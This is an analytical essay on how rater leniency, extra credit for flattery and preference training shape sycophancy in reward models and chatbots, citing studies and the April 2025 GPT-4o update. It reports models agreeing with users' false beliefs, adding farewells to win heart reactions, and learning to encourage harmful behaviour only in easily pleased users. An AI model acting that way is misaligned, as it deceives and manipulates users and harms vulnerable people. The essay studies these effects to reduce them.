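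Agreeableness might affect how a rater scores the two answers about the bakery plan in two ways. If she is generous to the model, she will score both answers higher, as Ruth does. If she feels for the would-be baker, she may prefer the answer that congratulates him, as Ines does. Sycophancy depends much more on the second tendency. But the appraisal studies measured generosity towards whoever did the work, so a correlation of 0.25 is evidence for the first tendency and very little evidence about the second.

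The closest parallel in this research is the manager's opinion of himself, because users often tell a chatbot what they think of their own work. The baker might write that he has spent months on the plan and is sure the bank will love it. A rater who reads this may think better of the plan and so prefer the answer that praises it, just as the government employees rated the same poor performance higher when the manager called it excellent.

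The effect may not occur without a face-to-face meeting, depending on why the self-assessment worked. If the employees feared an argument with a man who thought he had done well, the effect should shrink when raters never meet the user. If they treated his confidence as evidence that the work was better than it looked, the effect could occur in paid raters too. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because all six groups that saw a self-assessment also expected to meet him.

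If a user's confidence does influence paid raters, personality may be of little use in identifying the affected raters. The inflated self-assessment raised ratings by similar amounts whether raters were agreeable or not. Comparing raters with one another would not reveal this influence either.

Ordinary users who rate their own chats are more like employees commenting on their appraisals than managers writing them. The baker who clicks thumbs up or down, for example, is judging an assessment of his own plan. In a loosely comparable case, the Hong Kong agents' ratings of themselves had little to do with what colleagues thought of them (a correlation of 0.19, not significant) and more to do with personality. In an analysis of all five traits together, emotional stability rather than agreeableness predicted who overrated themselves. Confident users may be more likely than agreeable ones to reward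 an answer that calls their work impressive. Paid raters who write their own prompts may share some of this bias, especially if the prompts are about things they care about.

A direct test of agreeableness would be fairly cheap. Raters would fill in a reliable personality questionnaire before starting work, then score frank and flattering answers one at a time. The scores would show whether agreeable raters were equally generous to both kinds of answer or more generous to the flattering ones. In some prompts, the user could call the work excellent, and in others offer no opinion. About 120 raters would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 between agreeableness and overall generosity, though a difference between frank and flattering answers might be smaller and require more raters to detect.

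## When leniency reaches a reward model and when it cancels out

Even if agreeable people do rate more leniently, their leniency can affect a chatbot only through the training data. In the most common kind of preference training, the rater chooses between two answers. A lenient rater thinks better of both, so the leniency cancels out and doesn't reach the data.

### Why a comparison removes leniency

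The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who developed the theory of paired comparisons in the 1920s, noticed this when writing about judging handwriting. Someone in a mood "slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily" sees more merit in both specimens being compared. In 1978, Andrich expressed this algebraically in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* by giving each rater their own term.

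Suppose answer a has quality q_a and rater j has severity s_j, which is positive for a harsh rater and negative for a lenient one. Apart from random error, the rater perceives the answer's value as q_a − s_j. If the same rater compares it with answer b, the choice depends on the difference between the two perceived values:

(q_a − s_j) − (q_b − s_j) = q_a − q_b

The severity drops out. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that rater j prefers answer a is σ(q_a − q_b), whoever rater j is.

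In the earlier bakery example, the frank answer scores 1.2 and the flattering one 0.4. A harsh rater with a severity of 1 perceives these scores as 0.2 and −0.6, while a lenient rater with a severity of −1 perceives them as 2.2 and 1.4. The gap is 0.8 for both raters, so both choose the frank answer about 69% of the time.

Andrich points out that paired comparison itself subtracts out the rater's leniency. Nobody has to estimate how lenient each rater is, or assume anything about how leniency varies. British exam researchers came to prefer paired comparisons partly for this reason. They had previously asked judges whether an exam script was above or below a grade boundary, and the answer depended on the judge's severity. Bramley (2007) explains in *Paired Comparison Methods* that when judges only say which of two scripts is better, it doesn't matter how good they think either one is.

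The result carries over to reward models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that an idealised reward model with unlimited comparison data favours agreeing with a user's false belief only if raters tend to choose the answer that agrees over one that corrects the user. Uniform leniency does not favour either answer in such a pair. They also tested public reward models on prompts containing a user's mistake, and for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts the models scored agreement above correction on average. Uniform leniency cannot explain this result in models trained on comparisons.

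Training the language model provides a second safeguard. Adding three points to every answer to the bakery question doesn't change which answers the training favors. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) restate the general result in *KTO*, which is that two reward functions lead to the same best model if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. So leniency can be harmless even in numerical scores, provided the same raters score every answer to a given prompt.

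### What a comparison leaves in

Comparisons do not remove a rater's preference for flattery. If Ines adds f to her score for any flattering answer, her chance of choosing the frank one is σ(q_frank − q_flattering − f). With the same gap of 0.8 and an f of 1, that chance falls from 69% to 45%. Andrich makes the same distinction when he sets aside a rater's taste for one item, which affects every comparison involving that item.

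Inattention also affects the reward model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses comparisons from a product's users and estimates how attentive each user is, rather than how lenient. If half the raters picked at random, the frank answer's share of wins would fall from 69% to about 60%. The reward model would still score the frank answer higher, but the gap it learns would shrink from 0.8 to about 0.4.

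Leniency might still have an indirect effect. The algebra assumes that raters keep weighing quality even when both answers seem good enough. A lenient rater who is satisfied with both might choose the friendlier one to finish the task. Lenient raters would then tend to prefer flattery because of how they break near-ties, not because of the extra points they give. There seems to be no direct evidence for or against this.

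Comparing answers can also make some errors more common, at least when the rater is a language model. In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), a model's accuracy on adversarial examples was 52% when it judged answers one at a time, but 36% when it compared them. Prompting it to reason before comparing raised its accuracy only to 40%. A developer who switches to comparisons to avoid leniency should therefore check whether other errors increase.

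### Scores from different raters

Leniency does not cancel out when different people score the two answers. For example, a correct answer could have a quality of 0.5 and a flattering answer a quality of 0, while a harsh rater has a severity of 1 and a lenient rater has a severity of −1.

| Who scores what | Correct answer | Flattering answer | Correct answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater scores the correct answer, lenient rater the flattering one | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
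| Lenient rater scores the correct answer, harsh rater the flattering one | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the worse answer wins easily. Swapping the raters gives the correct answer an exaggerated lead, and averaging the two rows restores the true gap of 0.5.

So if a developer assigns raters at random, leniency is noise. With one randomly chosen rater per answer, the lead has a standard deviation of about 1.4, nearly three times the true gap. But a reward model learns from thousands of answers, and with 100 independently assigned raters for each kind of answer, the standard deviation falls to 0.14.

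Non-random assignment of raters to answers produces bias that more data will not remove. Suppose the lenient rater scores 62.5% of the flattering answers and 37.5% of the correct ones, and the harsh rater scores the rest. Both kinds of answer then average 0.25, so the correct answers lose their lead. With any stronger imbalance, the flattering answers average higher, even though neither rater prefers them.

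This could easily happen by accident. A developer might pay a strict team to score an older model's answers and, a few months later, a more generous team to score those of a newer and more flattering model. Converting the scores to pairs before fitting a Bradley-Terry model would not help, because the flattering answer would often already have the higher score and be labeled the winner.

*Rating, Judges and Fairness*, a short guide for people who run judged assessments, recommends either random assignment or a network of shared work that links the judges. Either design lets an analyst estimate each judge's severity and adjust for it.

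### HelpSteer2, where the same people scored both answers

The best-known public comparison of the two approaches is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia. It added comparisons to HelpSteer2, an existing dataset of numerical ratings. Raters saw a prompt with two answers, scored each on a five-point scale for five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and then said which answer was better and by how much. Most tasks had three to five raters each.

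The scores can train a regression reward model, which predicts the number a rater would give instead of which answer would win. It can also learn the raters' average leniency, as well as answer quality. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the best regression model scored 93.0 and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch 92.7. Training on the ratings first and then the comparisons gave 93.7, and a further adjustment raised this to 94.1, the highest score on the leaderboard in October 2024.

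Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little if the training method uses all the information in it. This does not show that leniency is harmless in general, because the same people scored both answers, so a generous rater raised both scores and most of the effect cancelled out. RewardBench's four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) also do not measure sycophancy separately.

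Some leniency could still remain in data like these. For the comparisons, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and averaged them, as in the original HelpSteer2. If a developer selects the three most similar scores separately for each answer, the two averages may come from different raters. Dropping outliers would limit the effect, but it would sometimes discard correct scores.

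### Thumbs up or down

With thumbs votes, leniency can hide the difference between two answers even when the same person judges both. Suppose the chance of a thumbs up is σ(q − s), which rises with the answer's quality q and falls with the rater's severity s.

| Rater's severity | Approval of the correct answer (quality 0.5) | Approval of the flattering answer (quality 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 50% |
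| −3 (very lenient) | 97% | 95% |

The rater with a severity of 0 separates the answers by 12 percentage points. The lenient rater separates them by only 2, because that rater nearly always gives both answers a thumbs up.

Andrich shows that a rater's severity cancels out of yes-or-no data only if the analyst uses just the pairs where that rater approved one item and rejected the other. In those pairs, both raters here approve the correct answer 62% of the time. But the rater with a severity of 0 produces such a split half the time, and the lenient rater only about 7% of the time. Ordinary chatbot users also rarely vote on two answers to the same prompt.

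Suppose a developer pools the votes without knowing who cast them. If each answer's voters are split evenly between the two types, the correct answer gets about 80% approval and the flattering answer gets 73%. The gap in logits shrinks from 0.5 to 0.39, but the correct answer still ranks higher. If the lenient raters vote only on flattering answers and the others only on correct ones, the flattering answer ranks higher, with 95% approval against 62% for the correct answer.

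Some training methods are designed for votes like these. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label for whether an answer was desirable, and its formula has no term for the rater. It raises the probability of desirable answers relative to a starting model and lowers that of undesirable ones, with less and less effect on answers that are already far from a reference point.

KTO has separate weights for thumbs up and thumbs down. If thumbs up are nine times as common, the recommended settings make each thumbs down count six to nine times as much. This compensates for raters being generous overall, but not for differences between them. A thumbs down from someone who almost never gives one counts the same as one from a habitual complainer. The safeguard about prompts doesn't carry over automatically either. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if KTO's reference point stays fixed,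 adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt can change the values KTO works with, even though comparisons between the answers stay the same.

In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But most of the labels came from comparison datasets, with the winner counted as desirable and the loser as undesirable. Uniform leniency cancels out in such comparisons, so these results do not show how well KTO handles real votes from raters who differ in leniency.

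### Feedback inside products

Chatbot users choose the topic, influence the answer by how they write, and decide whether to vote, so they are not randomly assigned to answers. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and Meta has published a detailed account of a similar method.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user would give a message a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a conversation.

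Suppose one user gives hearts freely and mostly wants company, while another asks about tax and never reacts to anything. The first user's hearts will go mostly to warm answers because companionship chats contain more of them. A reward model could attribute this pattern to the topic, but it may attribute some of it to the tone. Warm answers would then score higher even if each user reacted the same way to warm and plain answers.

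Meta's live test suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The company randomly assigned users to versions of its chatbot with different amounts of training on hearts, and each version received at least a million prompts. The version with the most such training received 28% more hearts than the one with none. Because assignment was random, the gain almost certainly came from the answers themselves rather than from differences in users' generosity.

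Those answers had a more positive tone, but some of the gain may have come from adding farewells to attract hearts. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, apparently because hearts often follow a farewell. The same version scored 16% lower on helpfulness, as measured by a separate reward model that Meta had trained on paid raters' comparisons. Han and colleagues also found that their heart-predicting model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

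Users choose whether to vote, which creates a further bias. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated a product in which dissatisfied users vote more often than satisfied ones. As they varied this skew from none to 30-to-1, the simple average of the votes missed the system's true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed outside information about how often users give a thumbs up and how far thumbs down outweigh them. Without that information, the corrections they tried were still off by 22 to 33 points.

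Here the people who vote are harsher than the average user, whereas a hearts-only button records only approval. Users' ordinary messages also lean towards complaint. In the conversations that *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) analyses, 1.25% of user messages were positive feedback, while 26.5% repeated a request with a correction or clarification. How lenient a product's users appear therefore depends a good deal on which signal the developer collects.

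A model can also learn which users are easy to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models with KTO on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In a therapy-like setting, some simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from what they wrote about themselves and encouraged only them. These users are closer to Ines than to Ruth because they gave better votes to validation in particular, whereas a user who approved of everything would have given the model no reason to favour it.

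### Ceilings, ties and strength labels

Leniency can matter even when one person scores both answers, if the scale has a top score. Ruth's extra point raised the useful frank answer from 6 to 7 and the better flattering one from 5 to 6, so the one-point gap remained. A rater who wanted to add two points would have to give both answers a 7, the top of the scale, and the gap would disappear.

This helps whichever answer is worse, so a ceiling helps flattering answers only where they are worse than the alternative. It can erase their disadvantage but can't make them score higher than the alternative. Pass marks have a similar effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that developers can use numerical scores in KTO by treating those above a threshold as desirable. If the threshold is 6, only the frank answer deserves to pass, but Ruth's extra point makes the flattering one pass too.

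Answers with equal scores often differ in quality. In HelpSteer2, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares scores on detailed criteria with direct preferences, found ties in about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria. Leniency may not be the cause, since a coarse scale produces ties even when raters are perfectly fair.

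When raters say how much better an answer is, uniform leniency still cancels out, but some people write "much better" where others would write "slightly better". One of the training methods that Wang and colleagues tested multiplies the effect of a pair by its strength, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. Suppose two raters find the frank bakery answer slightly better and Ines finds the flattering one much better. The frank answer wins by two votes to one, but a developer who trained on each vote with these weights would give flattery a total weight of 3 and frankness a total of 2.

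Nvidia's procedure would have discarded this pair, because it removes tasks on which the raters differ too widely. This limits the influence of one emphatic rater, but it keeps the pairs on which raters broadly agree, including any on which they all prefer flattery.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team had raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The team treated the top two levels as the same and discarded comparisons with weaker labels, so raters who used strong labels freely would have supplied more of the training data. Liu and colleagues propose keeping the weaker labels and defining them numerically, for example by telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Their method assumes that raters' labels are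 right on average, which would not hold if most raters overstated their preference for flattering answers.

### Whether leniency favours flattery

For absolute ratings, the effects of raters can be put into one equation, leaving aside ceilings and the distortion in thumbs votes:

observed lead = true lead − (S_frank − S_flattering) − F

The lead is the average score of frank answers minus that of flattering ones. S_frank is the average severity of the raters who scored frank answers, S_flattering is the corresponding average for flattering answers, and F is the average extra credit that raters give for flattery. If lenient and severe raters see the same mix of frank and flattering answers, the two S terms are equal and cancel, however generous the raters are. The terms are also equal when raters compare a frank answer with a flattering one, because the same rater judges both.

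The proposal's second premise, that leniency enters the training signal, is therefore false for ordinary comparisons but true for many absolute ratings. The third premise, that this leniency favours flattery, holds only if lenient raters see more of the flattering answers or are easier on them than on frank ones.

A developer can test for uneven assignment by estimating each rater's severity and checking who scored what. This requires knowing which judgements came from the same person. Companies can presumably link votes to accounts, but outsiders cannot, so they need a public dataset that identifies its raters. One is Reddit TL;DR, a collection of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used its worker IDs to group people with similar preferences in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*. Because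 the dataset consists of comparisons, it can show differences in taste but not in leniency.

Extra credit for flattery is harder to deal with because it survives in every feedback format. Shapira and colleagues suspect that it is largest when people judge answers to their own prompts, since someone who believes a mistake in their prompt will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. They have not tested this, but the bias would affect both users who rate a single answer with a thumbs up or down and users who choose between two answers.

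## Evidence that raters favour flattering answers, and that training amplifies this

The extra credit raters give for flattery matters more than how lenient they are overall. Uniform leniency raises every answer's score equally, so it doesn't change which answer wins a comparison, but extra credit for flattery can. In the public data this extra credit is usually small, and it varies considerably with who is rating and what the user has said. Training can turn even a small preference for flattery among raters into a strong tendency to flatter in the model.

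### What raters chose in public data

The study that most later work starts from is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of comparisons that Anthropic gathered from crowd workers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the raters' choices from these features:

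P(a beats b) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer a has more of the feature, −1 if answer b does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the two answers' scores broken into parts.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. Other things being equal, no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and a rise from 50% to 56% is a difference of only 0.24 logits.

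This regression does not distinguish between agreeing with users who are right and agreeing with users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* makes this distinction by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, in hh-rlhf and two other datasets. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging.

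| Dataset | Who chose | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the rejected answer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowd workers in the role of the user | 8.8% of pairs | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 6.6% | 6.5% |

When exactly one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, raters chose it about 58% of the time in hh-rlhf, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. These are rough estimates of a preference for flattery, because the two answers could also differ in length, accuracy or style. Three language models used as graders agreed only moderately about which answers were inappropriate, but all three found that preferred answers were more agreeable on average in every dataset.

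Results varied widely around these averages. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was only 3.4 points in hh-rlhf, and in Community Alignment raters preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. Raters generally favoured agreement more when the user seemed closed to criticism. In Chatbot Arena, where the voter is the user, people who were wrong but had invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

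The later study therefore weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. Much of the preference that Sharma and colleagues found was probably for justified agreement with users.

### Convincing answers to false beliefs

Ordinary comparisons may understate the problem, because many flattering answers are not very persuasive. Sharma and colleagues tested persuasive ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

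The researchers wrote a plain correction of the misconception in each prompt, and had a model write a fuller correction that explained the mistake. They also had it write 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this reply above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the fuller correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

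The 95% figure looks worse than it is, because the sycophantic reply was the one a similar reward model scored highest out of thousands, while the plain correction was a short statement that hadn't been selected this way. The 45% figure is more worrying, because there the sycophantic reply beat an answer that explained why the user was wrong.

Five crowd workers without internet access then chose between the sycophantic reply and the fuller correction. They usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. None of them was the user who supposedly held the belief, so the correction would not hurt their pride.

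### How people rate answers to their own problems

When the subject is personal, people rate flattering answers more highly than other answers. Cheng and colleagues had 804 people read about a conflict in which most observers thought the user was wrong. Each participant took the user's side and read a reply that either endorsed the user's actions or did not. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, or roughly half a point on a 7-point scale.

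Although these were absolute ratings, leniency cannot explain this gap because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions. The sycophantic chatbot also made people more certain that they were in the right, and controlling for personality and other traits hardly changed that effect. Susceptibility to flattery therefore seems widespread rather than limited to an agreeable minority.

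More flattery does not always earn higher ratings, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one instructed to be strongly sycophantic, and one with no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model, and in another, 198 people got its feedback on emails they had written.

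When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the accurate version, 59.6% for the version with no instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the version with no instructions, which already agreed with users most of the time.

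If paid raters behave the same way, they would push a blunt model towards flattery but might not push a flattering model much further. Each study had only about 50 people per version, which is too few to be sure. Participants may also have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its honesty.

### Where models favour flattery more than people do

A reward model or machine rater can have a stronger preference for flattery than any group of people, and correcting the human raters would not remove it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' preferences between pairs of answers that differed as little as possible except in flattery. They used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be more agreeable,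 and then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable language. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be similar in both.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the flattering answer about half the time. Three language models acting as raters (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75 to 85% of the time. Four reward models favoured the flattering answer slightly less often than people did.

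These reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, but the people hardly agreed with one another either. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds, and the average was 74.1%. Three people choosing at random would average 75%, so the majority verdict was close to random and a model could not be expected to match it.

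Such a result could mean that each person was undecided, or that some consistently liked flattery while others consistently disliked it. Nobody judged more than three pairs, so these votes cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart. The distinction matters for a statistical correction, which can use differences between raters only if those differences are consistent.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. The correlation between flattery and raters' choices was about the same in this data as in the experiment, where people were evenly split. So the training data contained a clear preference for lists that the reward models could learn, but little preference for flattery.

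Reward models may also defer to users because they can't work out the correct answer and have little else to go on. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models that had scored the correct answer higher switched to a wrong one after the user suggested it. On mathematics questions, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters switched 25.2% of the time, and one with 0.6 billion switched 59.6% of the time. The two belong to the same series, so differences between their raters are unlikely to explain the gap.

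Even raters who make no mistakes could teach a reward model to favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model may then learn to reward agreement itself, even with users who are wrong. Checking the raters' comparisons for errors would not reveal this problem, because the comparisons are correct.

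### How a small preference grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. Before training, the model has some probability of giving each possible answer to a prompt. Ideal training multiplies this probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model means a larger β. Dividing by Z, the average multiplier, makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

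P_new(answer) = P_start(answer) × e^(βr) / Z

Now let A be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. The chance that the model agrees changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers the starting model would give. It is positive when agreeing answers have larger multipliers on average than correcting ones. Training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when this is so. The same change can be written as

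p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where p is the starting model's chance of agreeing, and the two m terms are the average multipliers of agreeing and correcting answers. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

The mean reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. When training is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so sycophancy changes by roughly β × p(1 − p) times this gap. A positive gap means more sycophancy.

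The reward gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that a rater would choose the agreeing answer. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is unlimited data, the reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive. If the choices fit the model only roughly, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

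This statistic can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose that 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in each of nine mixed pairs, but only 1% do in a tenth pair, perhaps because that answer endorses something dangerous. The agreeing answers win 54% of the votes overall, but the log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative.

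The bakery example shows how training can turn a modest rater preference into a strong tendency to flatter. Suppose the starting model gives the flattering answer 30% of the time and 60% of raters choose that answer, a lead of about 0.4 logits. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of flattery by 60/40, or 1.5.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of flattering answers if 60% of raters prefer them | If 55% of raters prefer them |
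|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 34% |
| 5 | 76% | 54% |
| 10 | 96% | 76% |

In the last row of the table, the model almost never gives the frank answer, though 40% of raters preferred it. Cutting the share of raters who prefer the flattering answer from 60% to 55% slows the growth of flattery but does not reverse it. If 60% of raters preferred the frank answer, the same training would reduce flattery to less than 1%. A correction therefore helps much more if it makes the frank answer the preferred one than if it only narrows the flattering answer's lead.

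With strong training, a few answers with unusually high rewards can also matter more than the average reward. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while agreeing answers have a reward of 0 except for one in a hundred with a reward of 3. Correcting answers have a much higher average reward, but at β = 3 the average multiplier is about 82 for agreeing answers and 20 for correcting ones, so training increases agreement. Persuasive replies like those Sharma and colleagues selected from thousands of attempts could have this effect.

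### Tests of amplification

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a comment from a mistaken user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, and in others the user questioned the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored all of them with public reward models. The mean reward gap was positive, meaning the agreeing answers scored higher on average, on the 30 to 40% of prompts mentioned earlier. This share was slightly higher when the user questioned the model's first answer, and similar across several benchmarks and types of reward model.

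They then tested whether these gaps predicted how best-of-N sampling would change sycophancy. In this method, a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger N has much the same effect as stronger training. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had measured the gaps on a different model's answers, which makes this a fairer test.

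The model was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it, even though most prompts favoured correction. A minority of prompts can outweigh the rest because the formula depends on the size of each gap and on how uncertain the starting model was.

These experiments support the claim that the reward affects the model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence about raters, because the researchers did not measure how the reward models' own raters had judged mixed pairs. Some of the positive gaps could come from reward models that couldn't identify the right answer.

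Sharma and colleagues had earlier found mixed effects from the Claude 2 reward model. When it picked the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model more often repeated such mistakes and adjusted its feedback to suit what the user liked. The theory allows for both results, since whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the prompts and the starting model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy.

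The Claude 2 reward model picked less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The model had evidently learned something about the difference between truth and flattery from its training, but did not give it enough weight by default.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* tracked the amplification of sycophancy during training with a machine rater. The researchers had Claude write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions still rewarded it, such as those for social harmony, which favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with instructions emphasising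 the value and another with instructions emphasising its opposite.

After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points more common in the models trained to show the values. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore shows that a preference can grow with training, even without human raters, but not how large the effect usually is.

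### Courtesy, shared mistakes and rating one's own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might choose an answer that agrees with a false belief. The rater may know the user is wrong but prefer the answer that spares the user's feelings, or may share the mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. For example, someone who has never run a shop may see nothing wrong with 400 customers a day.

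Raters who favour agreement out of courtesy should do so whichever side the user takes, while raters with a false belief should do so only when the user shares it. Showing the same raters prompts from users with opposite views would help to distinguish these explanations. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment chose sycophantic replies more often when the misconception was harder to spot. That looks more like a lack of knowledge than courtesy, since raters have no obvious reason to be more polite about difficult subjects.

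Agreeableness could plausibly make a rater more courteous, but it has little to do with whether the rater knows the answer. A severe rater can be just as wrong as a lenient one. If most flattery in the data comes from shared mistakes, the proposal's focus on personality is misplaced. Giving raters time and a search engine would then probably help more.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is largest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because these raters share the mistakes in the prompts, while some independent raters will know better. If they are right, training on ratings from the prompts' writers will produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than training on ratings from other people.

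Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters, who write their own prompts, had by far the strongest preference for answers that agreed with mistaken claims about morals and relationships. But overall, preferred answers were more agreeable by a slightly wider margin in hh-rlhf (10.6 points) than in Chatbot Arena (8.6 points). These datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions.

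The experiments by Cheng and colleagues do not support the conjecture either. Sycophancy raised quality ratings by 0.64 points when people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and by 0.46 when they discussed their own. But the two figures are not properly comparable, because the first group read a single reply to a case chosen for its clear verdict, while the second had a long conversation about a more ambiguous case.

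Researchers could test this directly by asking people to write prompts about things they believe, some of them false, and generating two answers to each prompt, one that agrees with the writer and one that corrects them. The writer and several strangers would then choose between the same two answers. Training one reward model on the writers' choices and another on the strangers' would show whether any difference between the two groups carried over to the models.

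### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a sycophantic chatbot involved feedback from people rating answers to their own prompts. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

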